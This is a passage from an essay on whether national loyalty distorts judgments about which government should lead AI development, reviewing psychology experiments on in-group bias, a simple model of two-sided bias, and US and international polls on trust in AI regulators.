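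But that reason doesn't apply to everyone. A foreign government can use what it learns to blackmail people, refuse them visas or choose targets for air strikes, and it can pass the information to a regime an emigrant has fled. The emigrant expected both the United States and China to treat an outsider badly whenever their national interests required it. Americans may answer that their government owes more to its own citizens. That position is coherent, but they can't expect it to reassure the emigrant or present it as a defence of universal rights.

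### Risks to people outside the group

Partiality is hardest to defend when a country wants to take a risk that would fall mostly on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 300 million people in a world of 8 billion could save 3 million of its citizens by hurrying to develop medical AI, but that hurrying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected deaths from hurrying are 300,000 citizens and 7.7 million foreigners. A government that counted everyone equally would refuse, but one that gave each citizen at least 2.9 times as much weight as a foreigner would go ahead.

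Many parents give their own children far more weight than that. But although a father may rescue his daughter before three strangers, he may not kill three strangers to rescue her. The calculation leaves out this difference, since it counts deaths a government might cause the same as deaths it might fail to prevent. Goodin's examples suggest that extra concern for compatriots permits a government to help them first, but not to endanger foreigners for their benefit.

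A ban on all risks to foreigners would be too strict, because it would rule out international flights, which sometimes crash in other countries. Governments accept that risk by agreement, their citizens can fly too, and airlines can pay compensation. A country could share the benefits of AI and ask others to agree to the risks, but nobody could compensate the victims of an AI that killed everyone.

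Defenders of partiality can reply that a threatened country may protect itself even if this puts bystanders in some danger. If China were about to use AI to conquer the United States, Americans would not need Kenya's permission to respond. This argument is serious, but it depends on how likely the attack is and whether racing would prevent it, which are factual questions that patriots are badly placed to judge if Keller is right. Chinese officials can also make the same argument about the United States. If both governments act on it, each may expose its own citizens to more danger than an agreement would, so even a government that cared only about its own people would have a reason to negotiate.

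*Just patriotism?* (2011) defends attachment to imperfect countries, but recommends giving international institutions a much larger role in checking national self-preference. For AI, this might mean letting foreign experts examine a country's estimate of the risk before the country goes ahead. Those experts might exaggerate the danger, since their own people would bear most of it without receiving most of the benefits, but national officials are tempted to understate it.

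## Experiments on national bias in judgment

Keller's claim that loyalty distorts patriots' factual beliefs is partly psychological, and psychologists have been testing versions of it since the early 1960s. One of their main tools is the *label-swap experiment*, in which people judge the same act, text or proposal under different national or group labels. A researcher might show an AI safety plan to a few hundred Americans, telling a random half that it came from Washington and the rest that it came from Beijing. A large difference between the two groups' ratings would almost certainly come from the label, but it might not be bias, since who wrote a plan can be a good clue to what the plan will do. Psychologists disagree about how to distinguish bias from reasonable use of that clue.

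### Favoritism without a nation

People need very little reason to favour their own side. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would do so with no history of hostility and nothing to gain for themselves. Their subjects included 64 British schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to *Tajfel et al (1970)* on the teaching site Psychology Rocks. Some boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and the researchers told each one privately that he was an overestimator or an underestimator. They told others that they belonged with the admirers of Klee or of Kandinsky. The groups were in fact random, and no boy knew who else was in his, as FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains. Each boy then divided money between other anonymous boys.

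The boys favoured their own group. In one payment grid, the options ranged from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, to 19 and 25 points respectively. The boys leaned towards options that put their own group ahead, even though the 19 and 25 option would have given it the most points. An American who would rather have slow medical progress with America ahead than fast progress with China ahead has a similar preference.

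In-group favoritism may depend on there being exactly two sides. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, divided people into three groups and found no significant favoritism. One null result with artificial groups is weak evidence, but it suggests that describing AI as a race between two countries might make people's judgments more partisan.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the available experiments and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if groups made no difference. The gap was 0.19 when one person handed out money and 0.42 when each person's result depended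 on what the other did. The experiments also suggested that people favored insiders more by being generous to them than by punishing outsiders.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested the same thing with real nationalities and 18,411 people. In each of 12 decisions, a participant had 10 units of money, usually imaginary, and could give any number to a partner, who would receive double that number. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or a stranger of unknown nationality. On average, people gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39.

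The average gap was 0.22 standard deviations. It was 0.20 in Germany, 0.23 in the United States, 0.34 in Australia, 0.38 in China and 0.40 in Canada. China's gap was close to Canada's and Australia's, and people differed far more within countries than between them, so the result doesn't show that China is unusually nationalistic. Countries with a stronger rule of law showed about as much favoritism as others, which doesn't support the view that national favoritism is mainly a problem in authoritarian states.

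However, people may give compatriots more money out of partiality, which isn't a mistake of fact. The review article *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* points out that researchers often can't tell whether people care more about insiders or expect insiders to behave better. Romano and colleagues found some evidence of such expectations. Their participants expected compatriots to be more generous, and this expectation was associated with giving compatriots more. The expectation may have been right, since people everywhere favored their compatriots. To find out whether loyalty leads people into error, researchers have to ask them to make judgments rather than give money.

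### Cold War double standards

In 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-born American psychologist, travelled around the Soviet Union and talked to ordinary people in Russian. His 1961 article *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* reports that they described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other country was the aggressor, that its government deceived and exploited its people, that most of those people didn't really support it, and that its policy verged on madness.

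Bronfenbrenner's article was a traveller's report, not an experiment, and the people he met had reason to be careful about what they said to an American. The matching accusations also weren't equally accurate. The Soviet government banned opposition parties and censored every newspaper, so the accusation that it deceived its own people was more accurate than the same accusation against the American government. His observation is better evidence that people on both sides would have believed these accusations whether or not they were true.

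He also came across something close to a label swap in an American classroom. Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints the story. A child asked why Russian roads had trees along them. Other children suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, or that planting them made work for prisoners. When he asked why some American roads had trees, the children said the trees gave shade and kept the dust down.

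In a study published in 1965, Stuart Oskamp asked American university students to rate similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union, and they rated the American ones more favourably. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) tested American and French-Canadian students with some of his statements and some newer ones. Both groups applied a double standard, but the Americans' was stronger.

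The Canadian result makes the American one harder to interpret. French Canadians weren't rating their own country, so national pride can't explain why they judged the United States more leniently. They may have felt loyal to an ally or relied on similar news. They may also have been right to judge the two countries differently, because putting missiles in a country whose elected government agreed to them is different from putting them in a country whose government depends on the army of the state that sends them, even if a questionnaire describes both in the same words.

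The Americans' extra leniency is harder to justify, since both groups were rating the same acts. The gap between Americans and Canadians is therefore a better measure of national favoritism than the whole double standard. The gap could still understate that favoritism if the Canadians shared some of the Americans' bias. The same reasoning applies to AI. If Americans and Canadians both trust the US government with AI more than they trust China's, only the difference in how strongly the two groups prefer it can be clearly attributed to being American.

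### Peace plans under another name

Researchers can keep a written proposal the same and change only its supposed author, whereas acts that look alike can have different backgrounds. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) did this with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews liked a plan written by Israelis less when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it.

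The bias also appeared between political camps within one country. The second study also presented a proposal as the work of Israel's government, which was then dovish (more willing to compromise). Arabs considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Jewish hawks did too, even though the proposal was attributed to their own government, but Jewish doves did not. American safety researchers who distrust President Trump might likewise judge an AI plan from the White House less favorably than the same plan from the European Union. An experiment that compared only Americans with foreigners would miss this bias.

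Discounting a rival's proposal can be sensible. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, note that when the value of a deal is uncertain, an enemy's enthusiasm may mean that it mostly benefits the enemy. American officials have this kind of reason to scrutinize China's call to remove "technology barriers", since China would gain from it. But Malhotra and Ginges add that people have also discounted offers when the terms were largely or entirely clear, or when the other party wasn't an opponent, and suspicion of hidden terms is a weaker excuse in those cases.

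An experiment in spring 2006 found less hostility than the researchers had predicted. Interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial 2003 agreement on a two-state solution. They asked each person to imagine that polls showed majority support or opposition among Israelis and among Palestinians, or that no polling information was available. Of those who imagined Israeli support, 57 percent said they would vote for the agreement, compared with 39 percent of those who imagined Israeli opposition. Palestinian opinion made no significant difference, with 48 percent of those who imagined Palestinian support and 52 percent of those who imagined Palestinian opposition saying they would vote for the agreement.

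People seemed to care more about whether the two sides felt the same way. When the imagined polls matched, 55 percent would vote for the agreement, compared with 46 percent when they didn't, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Malhotra and Ginges think Israelis doubted a lopsided deal would last. If so, supporters of an AI treaty could win over some sceptics by showing that both sides dislike it equally.

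This null result is weak counter-evidence, because the imaginary polls barely changed what participants believed about Palestinian support. On a seven-point scale, agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords averaged 3.5 among people told to imagine this and 3.0 among people told to imagine the opposite. Another experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, gave Israeli Jews a news report about an Israeli concession. They rated the concession more highly if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it. A news story is probably more convincing than an instruction to imagine a poll, so on balance this evidence still suggests that an opponent's approval can make people like a proposal less.

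### How much credit nations give themselves

People also seem to overrate what their own country has achieved. Zaromb and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, asked 6,185 students in 35 countries how much their country had contributed to world history, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The average answer was 11 percent in Switzerland, 30 percent in the United States and 61 percent in Russia. The averages for all 35 countries added up to 1,156 percent.

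The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* objects that the question was vague, that students had no way to answer "don't know", and that they may not have realised that all countries' shares should add up to 100. It adds that there is no correct figure to compare their answers with. Russia, Britain and India probably did affect world history more than Norway, so a high number isn't in itself a sign of vanity.

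A study of the Second World War answers some of these objections. In *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,338 people from eight former Allied countries and three former Axis countries. People from the Allied countries first estimated their own country's share of the victory. All participants then divided 100 percent among the eight Allies and "other countries", so the researchers could also see what share outsiders gave each Ally.

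| Country | Own people's estimate, asked alone | Own people's estimate, dividing 100 percent | Average estimate by people from the other ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (rated by Russians) | 75 | 64 | 20 |
| United States | 54 | 37 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 29 | 19 |
| China | 37 | 17 | 3 |
| France | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Canada | 29 | 13 | 3 |
| Australia | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 14 | 5 | 2 |

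People in all eight Allied countries gave their own country more credit for winning World War II than outsiders gave it. When people thought only about their own country, their estimates of its share of the victory added up to 309 percent across the eight countries. These estimates still added up to 191 percent when each person's figures for the different countries had to total 100. Ignorance of basic facts doesn't explain this, because people from most of the countries got around 90 percent of the questions right on a test about the war.

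But the outsiders may have been wrong. They gave the United States more credit than the Soviet Union, which lost about 27 million people and did most of the fighting against the German army. The British historian Richard Overy wrote in 1997 that few people would still dispute that the Soviet effort was the most important factor in Germany's defeat. Of the ten groups of outsiders who rated the Soviet Union, all but the Chinese came from the United States or countries friendly to it. Everyone in the main survey also knew English well. They may have shared a version of history that leaves out much of the Eastern Front, in which case their errors would be correlated. The Russians had the most flattering view of their own country, but their estimate may have been closer to the truth than the outsiders'.

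Outsiders similarly gave China 3 percent, although it fought Japan for eight years and lost well over 10 million people. A third-party judge may be free of national pride and still know very little about the country. This matters for AI because people in much of the world learn about Chinese AI laboratories mainly from English-language news.

People can overestimate a place's importance without taking pride in it. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes experiments by Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues about an imaginary country called Oloram, where participants had no loyalty to any territory. Participants who were told that Oloram had 50 territories estimated that one of them had contributed an average of 12 percent of the country's history, although 2 percent would have been the natural guess. When Oloram had five territories, people who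 rated only one gave it 39 percent, while people who rated all five gave each the correct 20 percent.

People overestimated the territory because it was the only one they were thinking about. Knowing more about it increased the overestimate. When there were 20 territories, participants who had read detailed facts about one gave it 36 percent, while those who knew almost nothing about it gave it 14 percent.

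Loyalty probably adds to this effect. *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy* found that, among people from 12 American states, those who exaggerated their state's part in American history more tended to score higher on collective narcissism (roughly, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's own group) and to be worse with numbers. So the same exaggerated answer could come from pride, narrow attention or poor arithmetic, and only pride would count as in-group favoritism.

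### Motives and prior beliefs

Label-swap experiments have a similar problem, because motivated reasoning and ordinary prior beliefs can produce identical ratings. Suppose an American thinks 80 percent of AI safety plans from Washington are sincere but only 40 percent of those from Beijing, and a Chinese reader thinks the reverse. If a plan is useful only when it is sincere, each reader will value the same plan twice as highly when it is labeled as coming from their own country, even if neither wants to reach a particular conclusion. At least one of them started with mistaken beliefs, perhaps from patriotic schooling, but researchers can't tell from the ratings which one, or whether either reasoned badly about the plan itself.

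In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a problem with a correct answer. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, but the cream looks successful because 223 is the largest number in the table.

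Other participants saw the same numbers as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The researchers switched the column headings so that the correct answer supported bans for some people and counted against bans for others. In the skin cream version, people who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly. In the gun version, being good with numbers helped mostly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. As a result, Democrats and Republicans who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not.

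Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their abilities selectively. Skilled people accept the obvious answer if they like it, but if they don't, they keep calculating until they find the mistake. The study was about American political parties, but if national loyalty works the same way, the most skilled AI analysts in Washington and Beijing might be the hardest to correct.

The evidence that bias increases with numerical skill has since become much weaker. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, committing to a method and analysis before collecting the data, and didn't find convincing evidence of such an increase. This leaves less reason to think that numerically skilled people are more biased than others, though it doesn't show that they are free of bias.

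Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand questioned how to interpret such studies even when the pattern appears. Democrats and Republicans differ in their existing beliefs about gun laws as well as in what they want to be true. Someone who has read ten good studies in favour of a ban should recheck a table that seems to contradict them. The better she is with numbers, the more likely she is to find any error. She could therefore behave as Kahan's participants did because of her existing beliefs, without any wish to defend her party.

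*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but the effect wasn't larger among more sophisticated thinkers. Sophistication did seem to strengthen the influence of their prior beliefs.

Prior beliefs explain part of the pattern, but group identity still has an effect after adjusting for them. This remaining effect could overstate or understate the bias. A few survey questions measure a person's beliefs only roughly, so some of the effect may come from beliefs the questions missed. But people may also have acquired their beliefs through years of motivated reasoning, in which case adjusting for them hides some of the bias.

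When people judge who should lead in AI, the distinction affects how to correct their judgment more than it affects the judgment itself. Good evidence that China has kept similar promises should persuade an American whose distrust comes from prior beliefs, but probably not one who is defending her country's honour.

### A survey about an arms race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, describes two early survey experiments with Americans. In one, some people rated the quality of American AI research compared with that of other industrialised countries, and others answered the same question about Chinese AI research.

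Americans didn't favour their own country when rating AI research. 46 percent considered American research above average or the best in the world, while 52 percent said this about Chinese research. The United States was probably ahead, since 34 percent of those presenting papers at a major AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23 percent a Chinese one. GovAI suggests that news stories about China catching up may have influenced people's answers.

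This is evidence that national bias doesn't always take the form of boasting. But it concerns only whether people think their own side is ahead, not whether they think it would behave better. The fear of falling behind may also make people more eager to race.

In the other experiment, respondents learned that analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three messages. In the first, a senior official argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

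Only the message with Musk's warning clearly changed people's views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The official's patriotic argument and Hawking's appeal to common humanity made little difference. The experiment tested three messages on two questions, so one effect out of six could be partly luck, especially as Hawking's message contained much the same warning as Musk's. Respondents on average weakly supported both policies, and those who favoured one were hardly less likely to favour the other (a correlation of −0.05). Many Americans at the time apparently didn't think they had to choose between competing with China and cooperating with it.

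These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from before ChatGPT and before most people had used a chatbot for anything important. Neither experiment showed people the same AI policy attributed to two different countries, so the results can't show whether Americans would judge a Chinese safety rule more harshly than an identical American one. A good test would also have to measure what people already believed about each government's honesty, for the reasons Tappin and colleagues give.

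### From students and survey panels to experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who answered quickly about things they had no power over. People who advise governments on AI spend years on the subject, and their critics can read what they write. An expert who has studied fifty Chinese safety papers has less need to judge the next one by its country of origin, so she may be less biased than a student answering a questionnaire.

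Romano and colleagues found that more educated people showed only slightly less favoritism. That favoritism was in generosity, which may have little to do with how well someone weighs evidence about AI.

Expertise can make people more likely to overestimate the importance of the country they know best. An American AI safety researcher may know dozens of American colleagues, several laboratories' internal rules and the history of each dispute between them, but only two or three Chinese names. She is like the people who more than doubled their estimate of the importance of a single territory of Oloram after reading detailed facts about it. A Chinese researcher at a Beijing institute could make the same mistake about China, and neither researcher would have to be patriotic to make it.

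Studies of experts in other fields have found effects of nationality, though not always favouritism towards the expert's own country. Ann Link examined reviews of papers submitted to an American medical journal and reported in 1998 that American and foreign reviewers judged foreign papers similarly. Both groups judged American papers more favourably, the American reviewers especially so. The shared preference may reflect real quality, but quality can't easily explain why the Americans' preference was stronger. In a 2017 experiment by Matthew Harris and colleagues, English clinicians rated the same research summaries somewhat more highly when the labels suggested they came from a rich country.

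Later trials can prove medical reviewers wrong, and a forecaster who predicts next year's chip production finds out fairly soon whether she was right. But someone who predicts that her own government would use superhuman AI more wisely than its rival may never find out, because at most one of the two governments is likely to get the chance.

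## Surveys: how the verdict varies with the nationality of the person asked

Pollsters can measure how much trust in a government depends on where people live, but they can't test which government would use superhuman AI more wisely. Foreigners' answers are a useful comparison, though foreigners also have loyalties and gaps in their knowledge.

### Trust in four regulators

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of Americans and of 28,333 adults outside the United States. The table gives the percentage who had at least some trust, using figures from Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* and *Trust in the EU,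 U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. The median is the middle country's figure when the countries are ranked by this percentage.

| Regulator | Median of 25 countries | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 44 |
| European Union | 53 | 43 |
| United States | 37 | 44 |
| China | 27 | 13 |

People generally trusted their own country more than they trusted the United States or China. This could be in-group favoritism, but people can also have this preference without being biased. A government answers to its own citizens and writes rules for their circumstances, so an Indonesian can reasonably trust Indonesia most to make Indonesian rules and still think that other countries have better officials.

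Loyalty also explains some of the answers poorly. Only 22 percent of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI, while around 40 percent trusted the EU. Americans were split on their own government, with 44 percent trusting it and 47 percent not, and almost as many trusted the EU as trusted the US. By contrast, 89 percent of Indians trusted India. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people, so the answers partly reflected who was in office.

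Other polls also show that many Americans doubt their government. *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI at 31 percent. That was the lowest of any country in the comparison, where the average was 54 percent. In a Pew survey of 5,119 Americans, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

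### Why two sides' disagreement can't show who is biased

A simple model helps to separate bias from real differences. Let *d* be the true difference between how well countries A and B would handle AI, with a positive number meaning that A would do better. A judge from A leans towards A by an amount *a*, so she reports *d* + *a*. A judge from B leans the other way by *b* and reports *d* − *b*. Subtracting one report from the other gives

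(*d* + *a*) − (*d* − *b*) = *a* + *b*.

The disagreement between an American and a Chinese judge measures their total bias, but not how much of it belongs to each. Suppose the American rates the United States 30 points above China and the Chinese judge rates China 40 points above the United States, so they are 70 points apart. If the United States is 30 points better, the American is unbiased and the Chinese judge is off by 70. If China is 40 points better, the American is off by 70. If China is 5 points better, each is off by 35.

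This is why third-party judges are useful. An outsider with no lean would report *d*, and we could then work out *a* and *b* by comparison. But real outsiders may lean towards A by an amount *c*, and so report *d* + *c*.

In Pew's 2025 survey, the gap between Americans' trust in the United States and in China was 44 − 13, or 31 points. The gap between the medians was 37 − 27, or 10 points. If the medians stand for an outsider's report, Americans favoured their country by 21 points more than outsiders did. Only the difference between *a* and *c* is then known, and very different combinations fit it:

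| Outsiders' lean towards the US (*c*) | Americans' bias (*a*) | True difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | 0 | 31 |
| 0 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 31 | 0 |

If outsiders were strongly prejudiced against the United States, Americans could be entirely unbiased. If outsiders instead leaned slightly towards it, the two governments could be equally good. Pew had no Chinese sample, so the Chinese bias *b* remains unknown.

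### Why 21 points is not a measurement of American bias

Two thirds of the 21 points come from Americans' low opinion of China. They trusted the United States 7 points more than people in the median country did, and they trusted China 14 points less. Rivalry with China may therefore matter more here than pride in America, although Americans might just know more about the Chinese government than people in some other countries do.

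Europeans look similar to Americans on pride. A median of 54 percent in the nine EU countries trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 48 percent in the non-EU countries. That 6-point difference is close to the Americans' 7 points.

Americans also favoured their own country more than outsiders did, although they rated the EU almost as highly as their own government. They put the United States 1 point ahead of the EU, while the medians put the EU 16 points ahead, a difference of 17 points.

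Alliances probably push the outsiders' answers towards the United States. At least 15 of the other 24 countries are its military allies, and none is China's. Disputes with China also matter. Japanese adults, whose country has a territorial dispute with China, were especially distrustful, and only 7 percent trusted China to regulate AI. If *c* is positive for these reasons, 21 points understates the Americans' bias. But dislike of President Trump, who returned to office as the interviews began, could lower *c*.

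People's answers seem to depend partly on how they feel about a country in general. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. Probably few of these people had compared the two countries' AI rules. If they also relied on the same few news sources, their errors were probably correlated.

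Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia are closer to neutral, since neither the United States nor China has a treaty to defend any of them. (Kenya became a major non-NATO ally of the United States in 2024, but that status includes no promise to defend it.) In each country, at least half of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more people trusted China than distrusted it. They clearly didn't share Americans' alarm about China, but they may have been more trusting of regulators in general. People who were mainly excited about AI tended to trust every regulator more, sometimes by a wide margin. In Mexico, 56 percent of excited people trusted China, compared with 32 percent of worried people.

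Pew also took each median separately, so the gap between the medians can differ from the median gap within countries. In an invented example, trust in the United States and China is 65 and 60 percent in one country, 37 and 5 in a second, and 30 and 27 in a third. The medians are 37 and 27, 10 points apart, as in the real survey. But the gaps within the countries are 5, 32 and 3 points, so the median gap is only 5. Pew's figures for individual countries would allow a better calculation than its medians do.

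Finally, the model treats reports as estimates of *d*, whereas Pew counted how many people trusted each country by their own standard. If everyone thought the United States was barely good enough to trust and China was barely too bad, the gap would be 100 points even though people saw little difference between the two. The 21 points show that Americans compare the two countries differently from people elsewhere, but we can't tell from them how much of that difference is a mistake.

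### A different verdict in 2026

Pew asked about trust again in 2026, and China came out ahead in many of the places where Pew asked. The results are in the chapter "Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?" of Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), published in September. The survey covered 37 countries, but Pew asked the trust question in only 12 countries and regions, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026).

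Seven of these were middle-income countries, where a median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

The 2025 survey included none of those five places, so the difference between a 10-point American advantage and an 8-point Chinese one doesn't show that world opinion swung towards China. People in those places may also lean towards China for reasons unrelated to AI, just as people in NATO countries may lean towards the United States. Pakistan, for example, buys most of its imported weapons from China, and many Palestinians are angry with the United States for arming Israel.

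Opinion has also changed within countries. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that views of China have become more positive, and views of the United States more negative, across 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, said favourable views of China had climbed in many middle-income countries in the past year, which probably explains part of the result on AI.

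Australia shows how quickly an ally's opinion can change. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asks Australians how much they trust various countries to act responsibly in the world. In 2024, 56 percent trusted the United States and 17 percent trusted China, according to the institute's *Trust in global powers*. In its *2026 Report*, 31 percent trust the United States, while 24 percent trust China "somewhat" and at most a few percent trust it "a great deal". The American lead therefore shrank from 39 points to 7 or less in two years.

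Australia's alliance, language and political system stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. Australians may have been reacting sensibly to events, since V-Dem's experts also sharply lowered their rating of American democracy in this period. But a verdict that can change this much in two years is a weak basis for predicting how either government would behave over several decades. Anyone who cited outsiders' trust in America as evidence in 2024 should accept that this evidence is now weaker.

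### Who people think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that more Americans rated China ahead in AI than rated their own country ahead, the opposite of what one would expect from national pride. Of the 3,488 Americans who answered in June 2026, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

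The London consultancy Public First got nearly the reverse result at about the same time. In its poll, 51 percent of Americans said the United States was ahead and 24 percent said China was (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). If Public First's question did more to encourage people to choose a side, that could explain why more of them chose the United States, but not why fewer chose China. People who pick China when they could have said "not sure" should also pick it when pushed to choose. The wording or the samples must therefore have differed in some other way, and neither result is a safe guide to what Americans believe.

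Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In 11 of them, more people said that China was ahead in AI than said that the United States was. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* calls this "a clear majority" in each, but Chen's figure of at least 40 percent for Canada, Britain and France suggests that it was less than half in some. Futurism reports that the United States came out ahead only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. The first three all have territorial disputes with China, which may make people there reluctant to say that it is ahead, but four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

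The Next Web, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on hard benchmarks had shrunk to a few percentage points, so people could easily have been confused about which country was ahead. In Germany, 23 percent thought the United States was. The figure for Americans was 51 percent in Public First's survey and 12 percent in Pew's, so whether Americans look boastful or modest beside Germans depends on the survey used.

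Public First also asked whose AI models people trusted, and people trusted models from their own country most. Overall, Japanese models had the highest net trust (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them), at +22. American models had +16, and Chinese models were tenth with −8. Few people outside Japan have used a Japanese chatbot, so Japan's score probably reflects its general reputation. Most people who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

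### Differences by age and party

Americans disagree about how important it is for their country to lead in AI. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. In the table, each party's supporters include people who lean towards it.

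| Group | Extremely or very important (%) | Not too or not at all important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26 | 36 |
| Ages 30–49 | 37 | 25 |
| Ages 50–64 | 51 | 16 |
| Ages 65 and over | 56 | 11 |
| Republicans | 54 | 14 |
| Democrats | 34 | 29 |

Young Americans were less than half as likely as the oldest to consider American leadership extremely or very important. One poll can't show why. People may come to value it more as they age, or those who remember the Cold War may always have valued it more. Half of those with a bachelor's degree considered it extremely or very important, compared with 39 percent of those without one.

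Americans' beliefs about which country is ahead also vary by party. Among Democrats, 43 percent thought China was ahead and 9 percent thought the United States was. Among Republicans, the figures were 30 and 17 percent. In the 2025 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. That 18-point gap is almost as large as the 21 points in the worked example, and nationality can't explain it because all the respondents were American. The president was a Republican, so respondents in both parties may have been judging him more than their country.

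Opinion is also divided within third-party countries. In Spain, 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over, though in several countries older people were also more often unsure. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the political right trusted the United States, compared with 15 percent of those on the left. An Australian conservative may feel closer to American Republicans than to the Australian left. As in the experiments with Israeli peace plans, people's judgments may be swayed by loyalty to a political camp instead of a nation.

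### What people in China preferred

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an online panel to survey 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. They asked about kinds of regulation and not about particular governments.

Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference for international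 over national rules was about a quarter as large.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. People in China preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that China and the United States are the two dominant AI powers, and compare the result with research on trade and the environment in which people's views reflected their country's competitive position. The leading countries have the most freedom to lose under international rules, while people elsewhere would gain some say over what those countries do.

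These preferences may reflect partiality rather than bias. They are still a reason to be cautious about claims that either public is unusually selfish, because both were less keen on international rules than people in the other five countries, despite living under very different political systems.

The Chinese result also differs from Beijing's official plan, which names the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Fear of contradicting the government therefore can't easily explain why Chinese respondents chose national rules, although the plan also stresses national sovereignty. They may have imagined an international body that the United States would dominate. The proposals named no countries, so we can't use the answers to estimate the missing value of *b* in the model.

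### Trusting a regulator is different from wanting it in control

Pew asked who could regulate AI effectively, which mainly means making sensible rules for companies and enforcing them. The EU did well in 2025 even though it builds few of the most powerful models. Many of the people who trusted it may just have liked the idea of a regulator willing to restrain foreign technology companies, and would not necessarily want the EU to own a superhuman AI.

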